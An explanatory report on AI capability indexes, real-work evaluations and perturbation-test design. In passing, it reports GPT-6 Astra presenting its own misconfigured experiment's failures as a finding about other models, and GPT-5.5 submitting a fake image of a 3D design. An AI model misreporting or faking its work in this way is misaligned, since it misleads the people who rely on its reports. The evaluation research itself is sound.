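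Under the formula, only an infinitely capable model would score 100%, so Epoch's software treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this arbitrary cutoff affects the results. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% would, taken alone, put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99% would put it only 22 points above. A model's other scores moderate this effect, but it could grow as more models score 100%.

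Epoch AI's index also depends on the scores Epoch can find. Developers may publish only their best results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It can't correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

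### Same total, different strengths

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that a single number can't fully describe a model, and looked for cases where their formula predicted scores poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models worse. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on work with images.

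Epoch now also calculates separate scores for some fields. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 overall for GPT-6 Astra, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. Someone who picked GPT-6 Astra for programming because of its higher overall score would have chosen the weaker of the two on those benchmarks. (Epoch recalculates all scores as results come in. By late October the overall score had risen by three points for GPT-6 Astra and by two for Fable 5.1.)

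Even "software engineering" may be too broad a category. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long, multi-step work in a terminal, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to the software company MindStudio. Office work may be too broad as well. On Zapier's version of AutomationBench, the best score on human-resources tasks is 43.3%, by GPT-6.2 Astra, while the second-best model in another business area reached 60%.

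The newest models also do better on some tests than on others. In the November results from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the physics problems, on HLE-Diamond and on the accuracy of factual answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on Terminal-Bench-Science. It also led on building interactive 3D scenes and, by 79 to 75, on a trial benchmark for robotics, neither of which counts toward the index.

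How much a rise in an index matters to users also depends on its cause. AA-Omniscience measures both how many facts a model gets right and its hallucination rate, which is roughly how often it gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy had risen only modestly. Under the current weights, a fall of that size adds about two points to the index. For a user who can't check the answers, that improvement may matter more than a two-point rise from better physics scores.

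The score doesn't include cost or speed. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) uses figures from Artificial Analysis to report that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its 65 points. It produced almost four times as many tokens as the median model. That speed may be acceptable for an overnight job but not for a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task, so a buyer with many moderately hard tasks might do better with a lower-ranked model.

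### ARC-AGI-3: 100% or 70%?

The test setup can matter more than the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, and it must work out the rules and goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored below 1%. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9% and called the benchmark saturated. The foundation had recorded that score with an adapter for the provider's models. The same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and the highest reasoning effort (EconoTimes, 2026).

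The gap was still there in the next version. In November, ARC Prize verified scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Fable 5.2 was therefore almost nine points ahead on the same setup, but comparing its 79% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% would make it look 21 points behind.

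MindStudio suggests that the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. This would explain a large difference, since discovering the rules by trial and error is much harder if the model loses its earlier conclusions after each move. Testing with the adapter would also be reasonable if OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning, because customers would then get the stronger version. MindStudio objects to the comparison in OpenAI's launch chart, which set the adapted result for GPT-6 Astra beside results that older models achieved under less favorable conditions.

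The standard setup may also bias the comparison, because the same software can hinder one company's model more than another's. A fuller comparison would test every model both in the standard setup and with an adapter suited to it. Until someone does this, the 100% score shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with the right support, and the standard scores are the better guide to how it compares with Fable 5.2.

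### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, made by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Phan and colleagues introduced it in a January 2025 paper and reported that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which had tools. The tools probably account for some of the rise, but a gain of 66 percentage points is far too large for the setup alone to explain.

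The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis uses it in version 5.0 of its index and has moved the original exam to a list of legacy evaluations, which also includes GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest. The new version isn't far from saturation either. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October, and by mid-November both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored higher.

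Other hard tests have stayed hard for even less time. In 2025 Ho and colleagues listed Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult benchmarks in their data. OpenAI reported a score of 98% on a revised version when it announced GPT-6 Astra. Some benchmarks have harder levels to use once models master the easier ones. Epoch tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic level. At the hardest level the best model still wins only 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Models might have learned strategies from years of online discussion of the game, so Epoch also tested them on the game's 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest level, which is easier than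 the original's. Prior knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain all of its success.

Saturation affects the two indexes differently. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 97% adds the same amount to all their averages, so it no longer influences the ranking. Artificial Analysis has to replace such benchmarks, and scores from different versions of its index can't be compared. The Epoch method can keep an old benchmark, which still helps to place weaker models and link them to newer ones. But the method is less reliable for new benchmarks on which almost every model scores near zero. Those scores give little information about how hard the benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty.

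### Trying to automate Epoch

Models that score well on hard questions may not do well in a job. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that software can grade easily, and developers sometimes train their models for particular tests. In 2026 Epoch therefore began testing models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the results of the October round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

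The researchers graded the work by hand against lists of the requirements they would apply to an employee. If a model met all of them, Epoch could safely hand the task over to it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% each.

An average of 65% does not mean the models could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected every output, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but were less able to turn these into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A test of isolated questions would be unlikely to reveal this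 error, because the evaluator sets the token limit in such a test.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models for the November round, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. If the tasks and grading were the same in both rounds, OpenAI's leading model had not improved on Epoch's tasks, even though it had gained five points on the Artificial Analysis index.

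Some weaknesses recurred. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

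That preference is a reason to be careful with LLM judges, which several of the index's evaluations rely on. The Center for AI Safety has people grade the results of its Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. The center argues in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI worker. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D design. A judge has to open the project file and inspect the geometry to catch this, and a model that can't reliably operate the design software won't do so. OpenAI found a milder problem with GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, where the automatic grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

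Epoch's tests include only eleven tasks, too few to measure the gap between two models precisely. If that gap typically varies by 25 points from one task to the next, the standard error of the average gap is 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A measured lead of 17 points would then probably be real, but its true size could easily be 5 or 30. Each model also attempts each task only once, so we can't tell whether it would do as well a second time. The graders work for Epoch and judge the results by its own habits. An outside reader might be happy with a chart that breaks Epoch's style rules, just as other annotators might have accepted some of the emotion labels that ChatGPT lost points for in 2023.

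The selection of tasks also matters for the finding that no model met the standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. If evaluators remove tasks when models learn to do them, "no model met the standard on any task" can stay true for years while models take over more of the work. The result is good evidence that models could not yet replace Epoch's staff in late 2026, but weaker evidence of how much of the staff's time they could save.

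### Which jobs should a general test include?

A test of one research group can't represent the whole economy, and evaluators disagree about whether a general test should try to. GDPval covers tasks from a wide range of US jobs, and Epoch AI notes that hundreds of experts helped construct them. Models passed its human baseline soon after its release, and GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry professionals, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. Covering many occupations evidently didn't make the benchmark a good predictor of automation.

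Max Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think such broad coverage is a mistake (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). They object to benchmarks like GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choosing fields by their share of the economy or their place in O*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable models are worth their high price. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored only 12% when they launched it in early November 2026.

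This choice of fields makes sense if the aim is to follow progress at the frontier. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Testing the most expensive models on work that a cheap one can do would show little about what is new in them. But the choice depends on a revenue forecast that may be wrong. It also favors the AI industry's concerns, since two of the 11 fields are alignment and the use of AI to improve AI. A government office or an insurer would learn little from GDPx about whether a model could handle its paperwork, so the benchmark is better suited to tracking the frontier than to judging general competence.

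Other work benchmarks are narrower still. APEX-Agents draws its tasks from only three jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Professionals wrote the tasks, and the designers used language models to help make them harder. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much this made the tasks less representative of real work. Harder tasks help delay saturation, but scores on unusually hard tasks can understate how useful a model would be in everyday work.

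The choice of fields can change which model comes first. In late November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, even though it did poorly in software engineering. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index that month and did far better than Astra on Epoch's own work.

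## How is a perturbation test designed?

The scores described so far mostly come from a single wording of each item. A perturbation test shows how much they depend on that wording. The evaluator decides what should stay the same when an item changes, generates the changes, checks that the correct answer still holds, and decides how large the changes should be. The model then answers the original and altered items, and the evaluator compares the answers pair by pair.

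### What should stay the same?

Before changing an item, the evaluator has to work out how the change should affect a good model's answer. If someone misspells "buys" in the question about Mia's pens, the answer should still be $8. If Mia buys 15 pens instead of 12, she needs five sets of three, so the answer should become $10, and a model that still answers $8 is wrong even though its answer is stable.

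| Change | Altered question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pens cost $2 for 3. Mia buys 12. What does she pay? | $8 |
| Typos | Pens cosr $2 for 3. Mia buysd 12. Waht does she pay? | $8 |
| Split words | Pe ns cost $2 for 3. Mia bu ys 12. What does she pay? | $8 |
| Merged words | Penscost $2 for 3. Mia buys 12. Whatdoes she pay? | $8 |
| Padding | """""Pens cost $2 for 3. Mia buys 12. What does she pay?""""" | $8 |
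| Persona | You are a shop assistant. Pens cost $2 for 3. Mia buys 12. What does she pay? | $8 |
| Paraphrase | A shop sells pens at three for $2. How much do 12 pens cost Mia? | $8 |
| Irrelevant fact | Pens cost $2 for 3. Mia buys 12, five of them blue. What does she pay? | $8 |
| New number | Pens cost $2 for 3. Mia buys 15. What does she pay? | $10 |

Most perturbations are meaning-preserving, so they leave the task and its correct answer unchanged. *Brittlebench*, a tool by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), applies four groups of such changes to existing benchmarks. Word-level changes include typos, split and merged words, extra spaces and the deletion of short common words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording. Paraphrases replace words, rearrange the sentence or rewrite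 it freely.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the answer key still holds and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. Their definition does not depend on what happens inside the model. A typo can split a word into quite different tokens, but someone who types "buysd" still expects the answer to be $8.

Adding an irrelevant fact, such as an item's color in a question about its price, is a borderline case of changing the task. The answer stays the same, but the model has to work out that color doesn't affect the price, so it may fail because of poor reasoning rather than misreading. Changing a number changes the task outright, and researchers do this to find out whether a model can do the calculation or has memorized the answer.

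In multiple-choice tests, evaluators can also alter the options. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) shuffled them or replaced one with a phrase such as "None of these". When that phrase replaces the correct option, it becomes the correct answer.

The evaluator also has to decide which part of the prompt to alter. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put typos into the items but not the instructions, because garbled instructions might change the task.

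### Random changes, worst cases and unfamiliar data

Random typos show how a model copes with careless typing if they resemble real ones. An evaluator searching for the worst input instead tries many versions of an item and keeps any that make the model fail. Suppose a model answers 99% of misspelled versions of the pen question correctly. If the failures are independent, a search through 500 versions has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. The evaluator could then truthfully report that a few typos can make the model fail, although a user who made typos at random would rarely see this happen. Worst-case searches are still useful when a single failure would be serious.

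Out-of-distribution data differ from familiar data in some broader way, for example by coming from a new source, language or period. A question based on a wholesaler's invoices might be out-of-distribution for a model that has mostly seen school exercises. Such a question has no original version to compare it with. If the model scores lower on these questions, they may just be harder, so the evaluator needs another comparison, such as how well people do on them.

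### Generating the changes

Software can make most word-level changes by rule. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. To set the number of typos, it multiplies the number of words by a chosen typo rate and rounds the result. For each typo, it picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be picked as a four-letter one. The typo is more likely to fall later in the word. The program replaces a letter with one from a neighboring key, inserts an extra letter, deletes one, or swaps two adjacent letters typed with different hands. It then halves that word's chance of getting another typo.

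The pen question has 12 words, counting each number as one. A typo rate of 10% gives one typo, 40% gives five, and 70% gives eight. MulTypo never changes numbers, whether written in digits or in words, because a typo could turn 12 into 13 and change the answer from $8. Zhao and colleagues admit that leaving numbers intact makes the typos slightly less realistic.

People also judged whether the typos looked human. In English, they rated an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from a program that ignored the keyboard layout. Models also performed better on the realistic typos, so a test with arbitrary letter changes can make a model look more fragile than it would be with real users.

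Paraphrases are harder to produce by rule, so evaluators often have a language model write them. Romanou and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, point out that such a model may standardize the language and make the question easier. A small drop in score on paraphrases could then mean either that the tested model is robust or that the new questions are clearer than the originals.

### Does the correct answer still hold?

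Even a change that looks superficial can spoil a question. If a program deletes short common words, the pen question might become "Pens cost $2 3. Mia buys 12. What she pay?" The meaning of the 3 is now unclear, so a wrong answer wouldn't show that the model is fragile. Typos can also turn one real word into another, as in an example from Kodavali and Singh where "when" becomes "which".

Romanou and colleagues checked the four types of change most likely to do this kind of damage: typos, deleted short words, merged words and split words. An LLM judge, GPT-5, examined 100 altered items for each combination of benchmark and change, or 2,400 items across six benchmarks. (According to the main text, the judge checked every type of change, but the total fits the appendix, which describes only these four.) Three expert annotators examined 35 items for each combination. Both the judge and the annotators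 first decided whether the change had removed or altered something crucial, making the original answer unreliable. If it had, they recorded whether the damage was to a logical word, a mathematical expression, or a scientific term or constant.

The judge found only five failures, which means it passed 99.8% of the altered items. An alteration could fail by splitting a phrase such as "greater than" and obscuring the logic of the question. The 99.8% figure is probably too high, because the annotators agreed with each other in only 89% of cases and with the judge in 94%. With that much disagreement, they must have objected to more than one item in 500, unless their sample was unusually difficult. Invalid items matter most when the measured effect is small. If 3% of the altered items no longer had a valid answer, a drop of two or three points might have nothing to do with robustness.

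The three annotators rated the quality of the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Romanou and colleagues had included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check that the annotators would give them low ratings.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, applied a stricter rule to prompts that combined typos with phrasing that imitates English as a second language (ESL). An altered prompt passed only if it kept both its overall meaning and the key information for the task. Two members of the team compared each altered prompt in a sample with the original, and a third settled disagreements. They also rated readability, since a prompt can keep all its information and still be hard for a person to read.

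### How heavy should the changes be?

Tests that add typos can differ greatly in how much they change the text. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of being selected for typos and pads prompts with five characters at each end. Kodavali and Singh altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in a question. Liu, Yang and colleagues set MulTypo to 10%, 40% and 70%, and call the highest level a stress test rather than an imitation of everyday typing. A model's score at one level may be a poor guide to its score at another, so testing several levels helps show whether performance declines gradually or holds up until the text is nearly unreadable.

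Real prompts often have several faults at once. To test for this, Liu, Yang and colleagues made four versions of each item: clean, ESL-style, with typos, and with both. They then calculated

δ = (drop from ESL style + drop from typos) − drop from both together

If ESL phrasing alone lowers the score by three points, typos alone by four and the combination by nine, then δ is −2, because the combined drop is two points larger than the sum of the separate drops. A positive δ would mean that the effects overlap, for instance because both faults make the model fail on the same items.

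### Comparing answers in pairs

The evaluator should run the original and altered items with the same test setup and compare the result on each altered item with the result on its original. Some questions are much harder than others, and this pairing cancels out that difference.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right in the original wording and 760 with typos, a drop of four percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error of the drop would be about 1.9 points. If they came from the same items, with 60 going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, it would be √((0.08 − 0.04²) / 1,000), or about 0.9 points. Using the same items for both wordings therefore makes the same drop much stronger evidence, without requiring more questions.

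*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging answers can help when comparing two models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% would need to differ by about 11 points for a conventional significance test to detect the difference. Pairing the two models' answers to each question reduces this to about eight points, and also averaging several answers from each model reduces it to between two and four.

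To find out whether a model is sensitive to one particular detail, an evaluator also needs to measure how often its answers change when the question is only paraphrased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% of the answers changed. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. In other experiments, they used paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as the edit to the detail under study. An evaluator could test the effect of the blue pens in the same way, by comparing it with the effect of a rewording of similar size.

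### Drops, flips and rankings

The small invented test below shows how the usual measures work. A model answers four items in four wordings each.

| Item | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |
| B | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |
| C | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 4 |
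| Score | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |

The average drop is the original score minus the average score on the altered wordings. The three altered wordings average 58.3%, so the drop from the original 75% is 16.7 percentage points, or 22% of the original score. Papers use both figures, and the relative one is larger whenever the original score is below 100%.

The worst case can mean the lowest score in any one wording, which is 50% here. It can also mean the share of items that the model gets right in every wording, which is 50% too because only A and B qualify. The two figures differ when the model misses different items in different wordings. If typos had changed only item B from right to wrong, and padding only item C, the model would still score 50% in each of those wordings, but it would get only item A, or 25% of the items, right in every wording.

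The flip rate is the share of items on which the answer changes. It can be high even when the average score hardly changes, because gains and losses cancel out. In the example with 1,000 items, 80 answers changed between right and wrong, a flip rate of 8%, while the score fell by only four points. Some researchers, including Yang and colleagues, count any change of answer, so a model that answers $6 to the original pen question and $24 to the misspelled one has flipped, even though both answers are wrong.

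Flip rates miss changes in confidence that don't change the answer. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 95% to 85%, the model will usually still choose it. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities directly where they are available. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. For a yes-or-no question, the fall from 95% to 85% gives a value of about 0.02. Such measures detected real effects much more often than flip rates did, but many commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

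People who use a benchmark to choose a model may care more about whether the ranking changes. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moves. If two neighbors among six models swap places, ρ is 0.94. If the first model falls to last and the others each move up one place, ρ is 0.14. The formula uses only ranks, not scores, so a swap between two models that differ by 0.1 points counts as much as one between two that differ by ten.

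### How much of the variation comes from the wording?

A model can be wrong on an item because the item is hard for it, or because of how someone worded it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the model's results. Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0. If p is the share of all answers that are right, and pᵢ is the share for item i across the wordings, then

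total variance = p(1 − p)

prompt part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all items

item part = variance of pᵢ between items

The prompt part and the item part add up to the total variance. In the example above, 10 of the 16 answers are right, so p is 0.625 and the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. Items A, B and D contribute nothing to the prompt part because the wording never affected them. Item C was right half the time and contributes 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Averaged over the four items, the prompt part is 0.0625, and the remaining 0.172 is the item part.

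The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total variance. Here it is 0.0625 / 0.234, so about 27% of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from changes of wording, and the rest comes from differences between items.

The brittleness score can mislead when a model is very accurate. Suppose a second model gets 15 of the 16 answers right and fails only item C, and only with typos. Its total variance is 0.9375 × 0.0625, or 0.0586. Item C contributes 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, so the prompt part is 0.1875 / 4, or 0.0469. The brittleness score is therefore 80%, three times that of the first model, even though the second model is more accurate and its average drop is 8.3 points instead of 16.7. Its score is high because no item is consistently too hard for it, so most of its small variation comes from wording. This makes a brittleness score hard to interpret without the accuracy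 and the drop in percentage points.

Romanou and colleagues combine a model's results on several benchmarks into one score by adding up the prompt parts and dividing by the sum of the total variances, so benchmarks with more variance count for more. If the two results above came from one model on two benchmarks, its combined score would be 0.109 / 0.293, or 37%, well below the simple average of 53%. Heavier changes produce more flips, so brittleness scores from tests with different sets of changes aren't comparable.

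### One run per wording

The model's mixed results on item C in the table could come from sensitivity to wording or from chance. If the model has a 50% chance of getting C right whatever the wording, and answers each of four wordings once, it will give both right and wrong answers 87.5% of the time. The evaluator might then mistakenly blame the typos.

Repeating each wording separates the two explanations. If the model gets C right ten times out of ten in the original wording and never with typos, the typos matter. If it gets about five out of ten in both, it is unreliable on that item but not sensitive to typos. The variance then has three parts:

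total variance = item part + prompt part + variation between runs

Romanou and colleagues derive this version too, but they ran each wording only once and assumed that the variation between runs was close to zero. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, where answers can still differ slightly from run to run. They acknowledge that their prompt part includes any such variation and is therefore an upper limit.

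How much chance variation between answers matters depends on what the evaluator measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and variation between answers to the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. With one answer per prompt, chance differences in the number of ideas could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the prompts. These percentages probably don't carry over to questions with one correct answer, where a capable model has less room to vary.

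A full design that runs each of 30 wordings ten times needs 300 answers per question. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a smaller design that needs only 40. It runs a standard wording ten times to estimate the sampling noise and runs each of 30 variants once at temperature zero. This design assumes that the noise is similar for every wording.

The grader can also add variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyzed 141 safety items and found that differences between three LLM judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

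### The largest of several drops

Evaluators who try many wordings often report the one that lowers the score most. This exaggerates the effect, because noise probably accounts for part of the largest measured drop. If none of N wordings has any real effect, the largest apparent drop averages σ × m, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score and m is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives this formula for bidders at an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

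The table shows the results to expect if wording has no effect and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of two points.

| Number of wordings | Average largest drop | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 6 | 2.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 6.2 points |

The spread of scores across several wordings should therefore be compared with the spread across the same number of repeated runs on one wording. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that their own earlier draft had not done this. They were testing whether the name on an application affects a model's decision, and had compared the spread across six groups of names with the difference between only two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial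 disparity. But with normally distributed noise and no effect of the names, the expected ratio is already 2.25.

The main results of Romanou and colleagues are open to this objection because they give the largest drop in each group of changes. The word-level group contains six types of change and the other groups three each, so chance inflates the word-level figure more. But the inflation is probably small, because each drop is averaged over six benchmarks, which reduces the noise.

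One remedy is to pick the worst wording on half of the items and measure its drop on the other half, where the luck that made it look worst will not carry over. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used such a split to study the same problem in leaderboards, where the top model ranks first partly by luck. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on one half of the tasks differed from its score on the other half by an average of 2.4 points. A statistical correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

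Even with the split, the evaluator may pick the wrong wording as the worst. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) scores prompts by the group of test items on which they do worst. In one dataset, the group that appeared worst remained the worst in fewer than half of the random resamples. Reporting the drop for every wording, with its standard error, lets readers see whether the worst one stands out from the rest.

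## How much do typos, formatting and rewording lower scores?

How much scores fall depends heavily on how researchers choose the changes. The first tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly used worst-case changes and often found large losses. Newer tests apply changes by rule, and frontier models usually lose between zero and ten percentage points on them, although one test from August 2026 found a loss of almost 15.

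### ChatGPT and "Hog Kong"

In February 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT on altered and unfamiliar text in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. The altered text included 576 items from AdvGLUE, a set of short language tasks with typos, distractions and other changes added to mislead a model. Another 1,200 items came from ANLI, for which people wrote sentence pairs to trick models into misjudging whether one sentence follows from the other.

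ChatGPT got between 18% and 40% of the AdvGLUE items wrong, depending on the task, and 55% of the ANLI items. It still did better than all nine other models on every task. In one item, ChatGPT wrongly treated "What are the best things in Hog Kong?" and "What is the best thing in Hong Kong?" as different questions.

The paper calls these figures attack success rates, which should count only items that the model got right before the change. But the figures match percentages of all the altered items (39.9%, for example, is 59 out of 148), so they appear to be plain error rates. They show that ChatGPT often failed on altered text, but not how many of those items it would have failed without the changes.

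To test ChatGPT on text it was unlikely to have trained on, the researchers chose two datasets released in 2022. One has customer reviews from the online shop Flipkart, and the other, DDXPlus, has simulated patients whose disease the model must pick from a list of about 50. ChatGPT's F1 score on 331 reviews was 60.6%, level with that of a much smaller and older model. On 100 patients it scored 20.2%, the best of any model tested on that dataset, compared with 4% for guessing.

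We can't learn much about robustness from either result. The researchers conceded that reviews and medical cases are common online, so the data may have been familiar to ChatGPT. The answer key for the reviews is also questionable. One customer wrote that the product gave off smoke and burned, and ChatGPT lost a point for labeling the review negative because the key lists it as positive.

### Attacks on the instructions

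Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, altered the instructions instead of the items. A faulty instruction can do more damage, since an evaluator or a company may put the same one in front of thousands of items. (They originally called their benchmark PromptBench, which is now the name of a broader software library described in *PromptBench* (2023).)

They used seven attack methods to produce 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets. The methods search for alterations that lower the score, which took an average of about 100 passes through each dataset. The table shows how each kind of attack altered the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem", and the average loss it caused as a share of the original score.

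| Kind of attack | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | "calculate the answex to the following problem" | 17–21% |
| Words | "calculate the address to the following problem" | 31–33% |
| Added text | The random string "KjPJJ2a7RB" near the end | 11–12% |
| Whole instruction reworded | "Compute the result of" | 22% |

ChatGPT lost an average of 18% of its original score, while Vicuna, a small open model, lost 69%. GPT-4 lost only 8%, but the researchers could not afford to run the search against it and reused the instructions they had found with ChatGPT. Instructions that harmed one model usually did much less harm to another, so a search against GPT-4 itself would probably have produced bigger losses. Including three worked examples in the prompt reduced the average loss across models from about a third to 21%.

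The word-level figures are the most doubtful, because replacing a word can change the request, as when "calculate the answer" becomes "calculate the address". Five volunteers compared altered instructions with the originals and found at least 85% of the altered versions acceptable. They rejected one that told the model to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing between them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold without the unacceptable instructions.

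### GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad study of trustworthiness in OpenAI's models, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE items and their unaltered versions, using three prompt templates. With each model's worst template, the alterations lowered GPT-4's score by 9.9 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 14.4. The best system on the AdvGLUE leaderboard had lost 26.9 points. In one item, changing "unrelated" to "uernlated" changed GPT-4's answer from a correct "no" to a wrong "yes".

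The researchers then created harder items by searching for word changes that made three small open models answer wrongly. GPT-4's accuracy was 55.6% on the items made with one model, Alpaca, compared with 78.2% on the ordinary AdvGLUE items. Part of that fall is suspicious, because GPT-4 scored 23% on a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, where guessing would score about 50%. Either GPT-4 made many of the same mistakes as Alpaca, or some of the changes had altered the correct answer.

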